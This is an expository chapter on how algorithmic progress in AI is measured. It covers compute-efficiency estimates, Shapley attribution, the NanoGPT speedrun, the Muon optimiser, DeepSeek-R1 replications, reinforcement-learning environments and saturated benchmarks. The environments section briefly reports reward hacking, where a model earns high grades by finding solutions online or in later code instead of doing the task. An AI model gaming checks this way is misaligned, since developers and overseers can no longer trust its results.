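Analysts usually start from a list of models with their scores, training compute and release dates. They estimate how much the score rises with extra compute when the method stays the same, and attribute the rest of the improvement to algorithmic progress. This term covers any change that gives the same result with less compute, or a better result with the same compute.

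Suppose multiplying compute by ten adds 10 points to a model's score. A model from 2020 scores 50, and one from 2022 with ten times the compute scores 65. The extra compute accounts for 10 of the 15 points. Gaining the other five with the 2020 method would have taken another $10^{0.5} \approx 3.2$ times the compute, so methods became 3.2 times as efficient in two years, a factor of about 1.8 per year.

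*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this method to the way economists estimate technological progress, as the growth that capital and labour don't explain. This kind of remainder includes everything the analyst didn't measure, such as cleaner training text.

### Sharing out a joint gain

Dividing the credit becomes harder when two inputs help each other. In this invented example, a new method is worth much more to a group with a lot of compute:

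| | Old method | New method |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary compute | 50 | 55 |
| Ten times the compute | 60 | 80 |

The compute and the method together add 30 points. If we add the compute first, it adds 10 points and the method then adds 20. If we add the method first, it adds 5 and the compute then adds 25. Compute's share of the gain is therefore 33% or 83%, depending only on which we add first.

The Shapley method, which comes from game theory, averages over all possible orders. With $v$ for the score, compute receives

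$$\tfrac{1}{2}(60-50) + \tfrac{1}{2}(80-55) = 17.5$$

points and the method receives the other 12.5, a split of 58% to 42%. Each input keeps what it achieves alone (10 and 5 points), and the two share equally the 15 points that appear only when they are combined. The equal division is a convention. Nothing in the scores shows that it is right.

The effects of different inputs can also overlap, as those of modern techniques and extra data did in Karpathy's reconstruction of the 1989 digit reader. When each one's contribution is averaged over the two orders in which they can be added, the techniques account for 70% of the improvement and the data for 30%.

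### Early estimates, from chess to photographs

In 2013 Katja Grace compared progress in algorithms with progress in hardware in several fields, including chess, Go and physics simulation. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), by Hernandez and Brown, summarises her conclusion that gains from algorithms were roughly 50–100% as large as those from hardware. Her data were noisy and the comparison relied heavily on judgement. She advised treating the figures as optimistic, because people are more likely to notice problems where progress is fast, and problems with good measures probably improve faster.

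Hernandez and Brown measured how much compute it takes to train a neural network to match AlexNet, the winner of the 2012 ImageNet contest. They rebuilt 15 popular models and found that the amount had fallen 44-fold by 2019, halving about every 16 months.

Their answer depends on using AlexNet as the standard. If the target is easy, an old network can reach it with somewhat more compute, so better methods seem to matter little. An old network may never reach a hard target, however much compute it uses, so better methods then seem to explain nearly everything. Epoch AI reports that such estimates can vary by about a factor of ten depending on the target.

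Erdil and Besiroglu fitted a formula to about a hundred image-recognition models, rather than relying on a single target, and used the Shapley method to divide the gains among compute, algorithms and data. They attributed about 45% of progress on ImageNet to more compute, 45% to better algorithms and 10% to more data. They estimated that better algorithms had the same effect as doubling compute every nine months, with a 95% interval from 4 to 25 months. Hernandez and Brown's estimate of 16 months falls inside that interval, so the two studies don't conflict. Data's small share is unsurprising because ImageNet's standard training set did not grow.

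### Estimates for language models

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), the most widely used estimate, starts from the scaling law of 2022. It replaces the number of parameters $N$ and the number of training tokens $D$ with "effective" quantities that grow each year:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = N e^{g_N (Y - Y_0)} \qquad D_{\text{eff}} = D e^{g_D (Y - Y_0)}$$

where $Y$ is the year and $Y_0$ a reference year. If $g_N$ were 0.5, for example, a model would perform like one $e^{0.5} \approx 1.65$ times as large from the year before. Fitting the growth rates to 231 models from 2012 to 2023 gave a halving of the necessary compute every 8.4 months, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). The 95% interval is 4.5 to 14.3 months.

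This model assumes that all developers had equally good methods at any given time. Anson Ho, its lead author, has since called the assumption clearly false. In a February 2026 newsletter for Epoch AI, *The least understood driver of AI progress*, he relays an argument by Parker Whitfill that the assumption could bias the estimate in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower.

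A second problem is that compute and methods improved over the same years, so a regression can't easily tell them apart. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, dealt with this by studying families of models whose members differ in size but share the same data and methods. They first put 179 models on one scale using 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks. Each benchmark received a difficulty and each model a capability, chosen so that the gap between them predicted the model's score as well as possible. They then assumed that

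$$\text{capability} = k \ln(\text{compute}) + b$$

Within a family, $b$ stays constant, so the slope of the line gives $k$. Across three families of Meta's Llama models, $k$ averaged 0.168. Among leading models, $b$ rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of $e^{0.297/0.168} \approx 6$ a year.

$k$ is the weak point because it is based on only twelve models. Two of the families imply fourfold and fivefold falls a year, and the third implies a fall of about twentyfold. Ho and colleagues could not explain the difference, and their full range runs from no progress to 50-fold a year.

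*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives the highest estimate. It measures catch-up progress, the yearly reduction in the compute needed to match a capability that an earlier model already had. For each level of capability, the researcher drew a line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached it with less compute than any model before them. The compute needed fell 16-fold a year on the median line and 60-fold a year in a subjectively weighted average.

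Each line is based on only a few models, so a single pair can distort it. Ho gives the example of GPT-5, which came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used around a fifth of the training compute. A line through those two models would imply that the training compute needed for the same performance falls by a factor of $5^{12}$, or about 244 million, in a year. Catching up is also easier than leading because developers can use distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a large one. The usual figures count only the small model's training compute. DistilBERT, for instance, kept 97% of BERT's performance with 3% of the training compute, but training it required BERT.

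Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, estimated a separate efficiency for each large developer instead of assuming that all developers are equally good. They used the scores of 809 language models, released between late 2022 and early 2025, on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam. Progress shared by the whole field was worth a 7.5-fold increase in compute between the first and last parts of this period, or about 3.5-fold a year measured between the midpoints of those parts. Efficiency also varied among models from the same company. After adjusting for release date, a model at the 10th percentile of efficiency would have needed 41 times as much compute to match one from the same company at the 90th percentile.

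| Estimate | Field and period | Yearly fall in compute needed | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Images, 2012–2019 | 1.7× | not given |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Images | 2.5× | 1.4–8× |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Language, 2012–2023 | 2.7× | 1.8–6.3× |
| Ho and colleagues | Language, leading models | 6× | 1–50× |
| MIRI | Language, catch-up, 2023–2025 | 16× or 60× | 2–200× (forecast for the next year) |
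| Mertens and colleagues | Language, 2022–2025 | about 3.5× | not given |
| Epoch AI (Ho's best guess) | Language, including training after the main run | 10× | 2–50× |

The first three rows give yearly factors converted from doubling or halving times. Ho also recalculated the interval for the third row with newer data, which widened it to between 1.5 and 64.

### Which contributed more?

These ranges are too wide to tell whether compute or better methods contributed more to recent language models. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the training compute of the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. If the efficiency of methods grows by a factor $g$ a year, the two multiply, and compute's share of the combined growth is $\ln 5 / (\ln 5 + \ln g)$. This share is 59% if methods improve threefold a year and 41% if they improve tenfold. Over Ho's range of 2 to 50,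 it falls from 70% to 29%.

Mertens and colleagues give compute a much larger role, attributing 80–90% of the performance of the best models to it. They compare a Llama model with 70 billion parameters to OpenAI's later GPT-4.5 and estimate that training compute grew nearly 5,000-fold from one to the other. Growth of fivefold a year would give only 25-fold in two years. The two companies had spent very different amounts, so the comparison overstates how fast compute grew at the frontier and probably overstates compute's share of progress too.

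The same regression gives the opposite result for small models. The compute a major developer needed to score 15% on the exam, after subtracting what guessing would earn, fell 50-fold. Better methods, both shared and private, accounted for the entire reduction.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

All these estimates assume that a better method multiplies efficiency by the same factor in small and large models. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They combined the gains from individual methods to see whether these accounted for the 22,000-fold efficiency gain that the 2024 estimate implies for 2012–2023.

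They first removed modern improvements from a small Transformer one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same loss. Most improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate effects, including the change from LSTM to Transformer, predicts a 21.7-fold gain, but together the improvements produced only a 7.9-fold gain. Published estimates for improvements they didn't test (better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, and networks that use only some of their weights for each token) raise the total to about 76-fold, which is still almost 300 times too small.

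Gundlach and colleagues then trained LSTMs and Transformers of many sizes, from 1.6 million to 29 million parameters. The Transformer's advantage grew with scale. Excluding the part of the loss that no model can remove, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. But a Transformer without the improvements made after 2017 improved with compute at almost the same rate as a modern one, so those improvements were worth about the same at every size they tested.

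Extending the lines to $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, the trend value for notable models in 2023, gives most of the missing gain. The best models used more compute.

| Change | Gain at 2023 scale | Share of the total, on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTM to the Transformer | 352× | 72% |
| From the 2020 to the 2022 rule for dividing compute | 3.7× | 16% |
| Everything else | 2.6× | 12% |
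| Total | 3,360× | |

Two scale-dependent changes therefore make up 88% of the gain that Gundlach and colleagues can account for. Their total is still 6.5 times smaller than 22,000, and better data or many small innovations might explain the difference.

The size of these gains is much less certain than the pattern. The largest LSTM had about 20 million parameters, and the extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude of compute, so a small error in the slope changes the result a lot. The total in an earlier version of the paper was 6,930, about twice the current figure. Researchers have also spent years learning how to scale Transformers and very little time on LSTMs, so better LSTM settings might reduce the difference. Even so, when Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the two slopes by 25% in either direction, the two scale-dependent changes still accounted for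 most of the gain.

If the pattern is right, measured progress can continue even when nobody invents anything. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of modern Transformers that are identical except that each is trained with more compute than the last. Their efficiency relative to an LSTM given the same compute rises 63% each year, because the Transformer's advantage grows with compute. But they are always twice as efficient as a slightly simpler Transformer, so progress measured against that model is zero. A yearly rate of algorithmic progress therefore means little unless the analyst names the method used for comparison.

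The gain from better methods also depends on how much compute a group has. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that methods may have become only about 20 times as efficient over a decade at $10^{16}$ FLOP, a very small experiment by current standards. If hardware efficiency doubles every two years, it increases 32-fold in the same period. A small university group may therefore have gained more from better chips than from better algorithms, while the same algorithms made developers training at the 2023 scale several thousand times as efficient.

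### The cost of testing a scale-dependent idea

A method that outperforms the baseline only at large scale takes a lot of compute to validate. A single small run may not show its advantage, as with the crossing curves in the section on scaling laws, so a group has to train both the method and the baseline at several sizes.

The group in the first section had 2,000 GPU-hours a month, enough for 40 trials of 50 GPU-hours each. Suppose it now tests each idea at three scales, using 50, 500 and 5,000 GPU-hours. One idea then takes 5,550 GPU-hours, which is nearly three months of the budget and would cover 111 small trials. The largest run still uses only 100 times as much compute as the smallest, and a leading developer would have to extrapolate much further than that.

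Small tests can also make an innovation look more useful than it is. Ho quotes Alex Paino, who helped to train GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." A developer who relies on small runs therefore risks spending heavily on bad ideas, as well as discarding good ones.

Of the two changes that mattered most in Gundlach's reconstruction, the Transformer was easier to find. It already had a clear lead in small experiments, although they understated its eventual value. The gain from the 2022 rule for dividing compute was harder to see, because the old and new rules gave nearly the same efficiency at the sizes used in 2020. Porian and colleagues later recovered the rule with careful small experiments, but they needed more than 900 training runs.

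Some methods may be useful only on large models. Ho suggests that training models to reason at length would have been a waste of time on a model as small as GPT-2 and became valuable only at the scale of GPT-4 and its successors. Someone could have proposed the idea years earlier, but even a cleverly designed experiment would not have shown that it worked.

### Better data that looks like better algorithms

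Ho doubts that better algorithms alone could explain the fast rates he and others have measured. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, came out almost six years apart. If efficiency had improved tenfold a year, the later model would be about a million times as efficient, yet their designs are not that different. He thinks much of the gain comes from scale-dependent methods and probably even more from better training data.

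The argument about data comes mainly from Beren Millidge's essay *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025). Early language models learned from largely unsorted web pages. Developers now filter the text heavily, pay experts to write questions and worked answers, and use models to generate practice material for the tasks they want a new model to do. Millidge points out that Qwen3, a Chinese model from 2025, has practically the same architecture and training set-up as Meta's Llama 2 from 2023 but performs far better. He attributes nearly all of the difference to its data. He admits offering little detailed evidence and proposes training old and new designs on old and new data to settle the question.

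For *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (September 2026), Patel and Han combined publicly available training recipes and text collections representing the years from 2019 to 2025. They trained small models with up to $10^{19}$ FLOP and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. By 2025, better data had reduced the compute needed for a given score 12-fold, and better recipes 3.7-fold.

Patel and Han say data and recipe improvements are mostly independent, because simply adding a data effect and a recipe effect explains 88% of the variation in scores. Their compute figures, however, suggest more overlap. Independent gains would multiply to about 44-fold, but going from the 2019 data and recipe to those of 2025 brought only about a 15-fold gain over six years, or 1.57-fold a year. Part of the shortfall may be noise.

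The experiment is the most direct evidence so far that data matters, but it probably exaggerates the importance of data for large models. A small model can absorb little text and benefits a lot from careful selection, while a large one may do better with a bigger, less refined collection. Patel and Han also think that recipes helped prevent very large training runs from breaking down, a contribution they did not measure. The result also depends on the test used. Their newest text collection used a filter trained to predict which text improves a model's performance, while an older one, rich in scientific papers and computer code, did badly on a test of general English questions.

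The choice of test also partly explains why Gundlach and colleagues attributed a factor of at most three to data. They measured how well a model predicts text, and the loss on one collection of text is a poor guide to the value of another. Benchmark scores can rise because the data improved, but also because developers prepared their data with those benchmarks in mind. Some of the fast progress in the table may therefore be specific to the tests.

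Both explanations are probably partly right. In the year before Ho wrote, models improved although training compute grew little, which better data can explain more easily than scale-dependent methods can. Which one dominates matters for the pace of research, because small experiments remain useful if progress depends mostly on better data. A team can often compare two ways of filtering text with small training runs, provided the ranking holds for larger models.

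### Researchers as an input

None of these estimates includes the people who did the work. Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, include them through a standard formula from economics:

$$Y = A \times K^{0.2} \times L^{0.8}$$

Here $Y$ is research output, $K$ the stock of computing power, $L$ the number of researchers and $A$ a constant that sets the units. Doubling both inputs doubles output. Doubling only the researchers multiplies it by $2^{0.8} \approx 1.74$, and doubling only the compute multiplies it by $2^{0.2} \approx 1.15$.

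If compute doubles every two years, it grows $2^5 = 32$-fold in ten years. Since $32^{0.2} = 2$, this growth doubles output. Douglas and Verstyuk found that the numbers of AI papers and patents had doubled about every ten years. The match depends on the number of researchers, $L$, growing slowly. If $L$ had also doubled in the decade, output would have risen 3.5-fold.

The exponents come from income data, not from fitting the formula to AI results. In economic theory, if companies choose their inputs well and markets are competitive, each input's exponent equals its share of income. American research and development firms spent about 80% of their value added (sales minus purchases from other companies) on pay in 2017, which leaves an exponent of about 0.2 for capital. Capital's exponent for the American economy as a whole is about 0.45. Because the figure comes from separate data, its agreement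 with papers and patents is more impressive than that of a fitted curve would be.

But the payroll figure covers research firms of all kinds, including biology laboratories, which are a poor guide to companies that train language models. By the same reasoning, a company that spent as much on chips as on salaries would have an exponent of 0.5. The labour figures are also broad, because they count American computer scientists and systems analysts, most of whom don't work on AI. The formula also assumes that people and compute can replace each other to a particular degree, which a later section examines.

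Douglas and Verstyuk combined thousands of benchmark results into an index that doubled every 2.5 to 3 years, much faster than the ten years the formula predicts. They designed the index to rise also when researchers add new tasks, which accounts for some of the difference. Better algorithms may also raise benchmark scores more than they raise the number of papers.

The main reason may be that AI received a growing share of the world's computers, while the calculation assumes a constant share. Nvidia's revenue equaled 3% of American investment in computer equipment in 2010 and 18% in 2022. Over the same period, the compute used to train the most notable models doubled about every six months. If all the compute available for AI research had grown that fast, the formula would predict that output doubled every 30 months, close to the growth of the index. This is only a rough check, because the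 compute used to train record-breaking models can grow faster than the total.

### Why the shares are not separate causes

Each of these methods divides the result among the inputs after the fact, but none shows what would have happened if one input had stayed the same, because the inputs affect each other. Researchers find better methods by running experiments, so cheaper compute lets them test more ideas and train a larger final model. A commenter on the forum post *Algorithmic Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling Now* argues that most clever innovations would never have happened if the price of computing had stayed the same, because nobody would have done the trial and error behind them.

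In the invented example at the start of this section, compute's Shapley share was 17.5 of the 30 points, or 58%. That calculation uses the score of 55 for the new method with ordinary compute. But if researchers could only find the new method by experimenting with ten times the compute, then without the extra compute they would have neither the larger model nor the new method, and the score would stay at 50. All 30 points would then depend on compute, although its Shapley share would still be 58%. Without the researchers' work on the new method, the score would be 60, so 20 points would depend on them as well. The two figures add up to 50 rather than 30 because the last 20 points needed both.

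Research also affected compute, since companies bought far more of it after researchers had found methods that used it well. Some of the growth credited to compute is therefore a result of earlier research. Ho suggests studying what happens to progress when researchers run short of compute, which would directly measure at least one of these effects.

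## Fast public tests and exhausted benchmarks, 2023–2026

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest that began in 2024, challenges entrants to train a small language model to a set error as fast as possible on eight GPUs. Because the hardware and data are fixed, the contest measures improvements in method more directly than most comparisons do. The record fell from 45 minutes in May 2024 to 77.5 seconds in June 2026.

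### The NanoGPT speedrun

The starting point was a program by Andrej Karpathy that trained a copy of the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, in 45 minutes on eight Nvidia H100 GPUs. The model reached a loss of 3.28 on text withheld from training, taken from FineWeb, a public collection of web pages. That loss is equivalent to choosing each token from about 27 equally likely options ($e^{3.28} \approx 27$).

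*Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, 2024) turned this into a contest with only three rules. Contestants may not change the stream of training or test text. They must submit enough runs to show, at the 1% significance level, that their average loss is no higher than 3.28. They may not use extra compiler settings, some of which save a few seconds of training but add half an hour of preparation.

| Date | Record time | Main change |
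|---|---|---|
| 28 May 2024 | 45 min | Karpathy's program |
| 6 June 2024 | 31.4 min | Better learning rate and a newer way of marking word positions |
| 4 October 2024 | 24.9 min | The Muon optimiser |
| 14 October 2024 | 15.2 min | New activation function and other design changes |
| 19 November 2024 | 5.03 min | Faster software for attention |
| 16 January 2025 | 2.99 min | Several small changes by six people |
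| March 2026 | 1.43 min (86 s) | The 77th record |
| May 2026 | 81.2 s | An adjustable gate on attention |
| June 2026 | 77.5 s | A set of changes found by an AI system |

The last of these times is the company's own figure, from Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026). Progress was uneven. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, the record stayed near three minutes from January to July 2025, then fell to 2 minutes 20 seconds by autumn.

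Each record is a complete, public version of the training code, so the next contestant can start from it. In two weeks of October 2024, five successive records cut the time from 31.4 to 12.0 minutes. Muon appeared in the first of these, and a later one spread Muon's extra calculations over all eight GPUs.

Each record also reduces the compute needed for the next experiment. A run used 6 GPU-hours in May 2024 and uses 0.17 at the latest speed. With 2,000 GPU-hours a month, the group in the first section could have made about 330 runs a month then and could make more than 11,000 now. The actual number would be lower because the code also needs untimed preparation, which took about five minutes on a first run in early 2025. If every run needed that long, the group could make about 2,400 a month.

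The remaining gains are small, however. Three Yale students ran dozens of failed experiments before they took 0.6 seconds off the record (djdumpling, *modded nanoGPT WR*, 2026).

METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, classified the 77 records that 36 contributors had set by March 2026. Together, the records made training 31 times faster. Ideas taken directly from existing papers and software account for a factor of 6.7, ideas that contestants substantially adapted for 3.0, and ideas they invented for 1.6. The classification involves a lot of judgement and leaves out failed attempts, but it suggests that contestants mostly tested and combined existing methods. Invented ideas became more common later, appearing in one of the first 20 records and about a third of the rest.

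The contest fixes the training text, so it can't reward better data, which Patel and Han found to matter more than better recipes. Some of its tricks may also work only on small models, as Jordan concedes. But he enlarged the October 2024 version to 1.5 billion parameters and found that it matched the largest GPT-2 on one benchmark for $233 of computing, compared with $576 for Karpathy's program.

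Other researchers have copied the format. *Speedrunning Tabular Foundation Model Pretraining* describes a contest to pretrain models that make predictions from tables of data. The time needed on a single GPU has fallen from 74 minutes to 55 seconds.

### Muon, from a contest entry to Kimi K2

Muon is an optimiser, the part of a training program that turns the corrections from backpropagation into changes to the weights. The usual optimiser, AdamW, sets the size of each weight's change separately. Muon works on a layer's whole table of weights. It accumulates recent corrections in a matrix $M$, splits $M$ into separate directions, and gives all of them the same strength:

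$$M = U \Sigma V^{T}, \qquad W \leftarrow W - \eta\, U V^{T}$$

Here $\Sigma$ holds the original strengths of the directions. The update leaves $\Sigma$ out because a few strong directions would otherwise dominate, and the network would learn little from the rest.

Computing $U$ and $V$ exactly at every step would be too slow. Muon approximates their product with a calculation that changes each strength $x$ as follows:

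$$f(x) = 3.4445x - 4.7750x^3 + 2.0315x^5$$

If one direction starts with strength 0.9 and another with 0.01, after five rounds they are at 0.68 and 0.70. The calculation consists of matrix products, so it suits GPUs, and Jordan found that it added less than 2% to the running time.

Jordan had worked out many of the details in an earlier speedrun on CIFAR-10, the small image collection from 2009. He got the idea for the calculation from a draft paper by Jeremy Bernstein and Laker Newhouse, which Bernstein had sent him. Jordan and Bernstein entered Muon in the contest on 4 October 2024.

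The Chinese company Moonshot AI then tried Muon on larger models. *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* (Liu, Su et al., 2025) reported that the original version lost its advantage as models and training runs grew, because some weights became too large. The team added weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. The typical size of an update also depended on the shape of the matrix. Before multiplication by the learning rate, it is $1/\sqrt{\max(A,B)}$ for a matrix with $A$ rows and $B$ columns, or 0.031 if the longer side is 1,024 and 0.011 if it is 8,192. Multiplying the update by $0.2\sqrt{\max(A,B)}$ makes its typical size 0.2 whatever the matrix's shape. This is close to the size of AdamW's updates, so developers can reuse settings they have tuned for AdamW.

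Liu and colleagues estimated that, with these changes, Muon needed 52% as much compute as AdamW. They used it to train a 16-billion-parameter model, which Moonshot released in February 2025.

In July 2025, nine months after Muon's first record, *Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025) described a Moonshot model that uses 32 billion of its trillion parameters for each token. Moonshot trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens using a version of Muon with an extra safeguard against instability, and the loss never spiked. PyTorch now includes Muon and lets users choose either Jordan's or Moonshot's rule for the size of updates.

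Moonshot also had some luck with its software. Muon needs each layer's complete matrix, but large training systems divide matrices among many chips. *Dion3* (2026) explains that the software of the time happened to keep most of them whole, and that Kimi K2's design uses many small matrices, which take little compute to process. Newer versions of the software no longer keep most matrices whole. A developer who tried Muon with a different design or newer software might have decided it was too slow, much as in Hooker's hardware lottery.

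### Smaller gains over a tuned baseline

Kimi K2 shows that Muon works at large scale but not how much it saves, because nobody has trained the same model with AdamW. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) compared AdamW with ten alternatives, many of them claimed by their inventors to be 1.4 to 2 times as fast. They trained models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters on 20 to 160 tokens per parameter, which is one to eight times the amount Hoffmann and colleagues had recommended. For models with up to half a billion parameters, they tuned every optimiser one setting at a time until no further change helped.

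Much of the claimed advantage came from weak baselines. In a recipe that many earlier papers had used, changing only AdamW's learning rate made a 100-million-parameter model train up to twice as fast, which could by itself explain a claimed twofold gain.

Wen and colleagues found that no alternative optimiser was more than 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW, measured by the number of training tokens needed. The speedup from Muon and similar optimisers fell from about 1.4 times for the smallest models to 1.1 times for those with 1.2 billion parameters. These optimisers can also take up to 10% longer per token, which could cancel nearly all of the gain for the 1.2-billion-parameter models.

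The difference matters for a large run. By the formula $6ND$, Kimi K2 took about 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. With AdamW it would have taken 5.7 × 10²⁴ if Moonshot's estimate is right, but 3.3 × 10²⁴ if Muon is only 1.1 times as efficient.

Later experiments don't show the decline continuing until Muon is worse than AdamW. In *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026), Muon matched or beat AdamW on models with 30 and 72 billion parameters, and its results improved further with larger batches while AdamW's did not. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) also found that Muon works better than AdamW with large batches. Developers of large models use large batches to keep thousands of chips busy, so small experiments may understate Muon's value to them.

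Batch size may also explain why another re-test in 2025, by Semenov and colleagues, ranked two other optimisers above Muon. Its most thorough experiments used batches of 20,000 to 100,000 tokens, while Wen and colleagues used at least 400,000. Wen's team had 128 of Google's AI chips, which need large batches to run efficiently, whereas Semenov's team seems to have used one to eight H100s. A group's hardware can therefore affect which method it finds best.

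Wen and colleagues also found that the ranking of two optimisers can reverse late in a run, when the learning rate falls. Researchers who stop unpromising runs early to save compute may therefore discard the better method.

### DeepSeek-R1 and its replications

Speedrun contestants publish everything needed to repeat a result, but companies usually publish less. OpenAI showed in September 2024 that a model could improve greatly by learning to reason at length before answering, but did not explain how it trained the model. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a similar model, R1, on 20 January 2025. It published the weights, a description of the method and six smaller models distilled from R1, but not the training data or code.

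In DeepSeek's method, the model writes a group of answers to each problem and a program gives each answer a reward $r_i$, such as 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. Training then makes an answer more or less likely according to

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma}$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the group's average reward and $\sigma$ the standard deviation. If 16 of 64 answers are correct, each correct one gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If the answers are all correct or all wrong, none stands out and the model learns nothing.

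The first small replications took less than a week. On 24 January, Jiayi Pan and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, announced that they had trained a small model this way to solve number puzzles for under $30. A group at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology followed a day later with a seven-billion-parameter model trained on 8,000 mathematics problems. Hugging Face then started Open-R1, a project to rebuild the missing data and code.

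Matching DeepSeek's reported scores took longer. Yu, Zhang and colleagues tried to repeat one of its experiments with a 32-billion-parameter model in *DAPO* (2025). DeepSeek had reported 47% on AIME, an American school mathematics contest, but their first attempt reached only 30%. After four changes to the method, they reached 50% and published their code and data, eight weeks after R1's release. They had to rediscover details missing from the published description, and every other group without access to DeepSeek's code faced the same problem.

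A year's AIME has only 30 problems. If Wang's results for HumanEval carry over, a score difference on so few problems must be about 5 to 9 points to be significant, even after averaging over repeated answers. The first attempt was therefore clearly worse than DeepSeek's, but the final three-point lead could be due to chance.

The choice of model could also make a replication look more successful than it was. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a Qwen model with random rewards, and its score on a mathematics test rose by 21 points, compared with 29 points with correct rewards. Other model families gained little or nothing from random rewards. Many replications used Qwen models, so part of the improvement they reported may have come from abilities the models already had.

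### Reinforcement-learning environments

R1's training method needs many problems whose answers a program can check. Developers get them from reinforcement-learning environments, where a model acts, a program grades the result, and the developer trains the model on the grade. For Epoch AI's newsletter in January 2026, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people from AI companies and the start-ups that sell such environments. One environment may be a copy of a spreadsheet program, with tasks such as building a table of revenue by region. Another may be a code repository with a bug and tests that check whether the model has fixed it.

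| Item | Reported price |
|---|---|
| One task | Usually $200–2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| Copy of a website | About $20,000 |
| Faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 |
| Contract with a supplier | Often six or seven figures a quarter |

The price for a website copy comes from SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, which counts more than 35 companies in the business. Exclusive rights cost four to five times as much as shared ones. Anthropic reportedly discussed spending over a billion dollars on environments in a year, much less than leading companies spend on compute.

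The compute used on a task can cost more than the task itself. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* assumes 64 attempts per task, 500,000 tokens per attempt and $15 per million tokens, which comes to $480 per training run, or $2,400 if a developer uses the task in five runs. Mechanize sells environments, so it has an interest in this argument, and $15 may be well above a developer's own cost. At $3 per million tokens, five runs would cost $480, still more than the cheapest tasks.

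The people Barber and Denain interviewed worried most about reward hacking, where a model gets a high grade without doing the task. It might find the solution online, or in a later version of the repository where someone has already fixed the bug. Suppliers need many rounds of checking to prevent this.

Tasks must also have the right difficulty. Several interviewees wanted a model to succeed in at least 2–3% of attempts. At a 2% success rate, about 27% of 64-attempt groups contain no successes, so the model learns nothing from them.

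Several interviewees said the main limit on supply is managing the experts who write tasks and checking their work. Finding those experts is not especially hard, according to one founder. Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* argues that a rapid improvement in the quality of environments is unlikely to push AI progress above its existing trend.

An environment, like a benchmark, consists of a task and a scoring rule, but if one company owns it, other researchers can't use it to compare methods. Some suppliers do share their work, such as Prime Intellect, which according to AI Engineer runs a public hub with contributions from hundreds of builders. But the most elaborate environments are expensive, and buyers pay extra to keep them from competitors. University groups may therefore be unable to test whether a company's training method is better than their own or the company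 just has better tasks.

### Benchmarks that lasted months

Public tests have also become obsolete faster. GLUE, a language test from 2018, started with scores well above zero and took 15 months to reach the human baseline. FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch AI's set of research-level mathematics problems, was almost fully solved in about 14 months. When it appeared in July 2025 with 50 problems, the best model solved about 5%. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and then solved the last problem no AI had solved, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch AI declared the test saturated, meaning that scores were too close to the maximum to separate the best models.

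Those scores come from different versions of the test. In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and reduced Tier 4 to 43 problems. The corrections can't explain a rise of more than 90 points, but they cast doubt on smaller differences between models in the first year.

Scores rose even faster on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. People can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30% in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% on 3 September.

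On the same day, Astra scored 99.9% with a different harness (the software that presents the puzzles to the model and carries out its moves). That harness used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's memory of earlier moves. The foundation uses the 62.7% score to compare Astra with other models. Changing only the harness moved the score by 37 points, more than most claimed improvements in AI research, so scores from different harnesses are weak evidence of which model is better.

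SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming problems from real projects, and each project's own tests decide whether a model has solved a problem. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped using it after an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 82 of these (59.4%) had tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training. It recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, but later withdrew that recommendation after finding flawed tasks there too.

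### How a worn-out test slows validation

On a saturated benchmark, even a much better method can't score significantly higher than the baseline. Suppose a new method solves every problem that the baseline solves and some that it misses. If each method answers once, the usual statistical test for paired results requires at least six of these extra solutions for significance at the 5% level, because six coin tosses all land the same way with probability $2 \times (1/2)^6 \approx 3\%$, while five do so with probability 6%. On a benchmark with 43 problems, a baseline that solves 38 (88%) leaves only five, so no method can significantly outperform it. Tier 4 therefore stopped being useful for showing that a new method beats a strong baseline well before anyone reached 97.6%.

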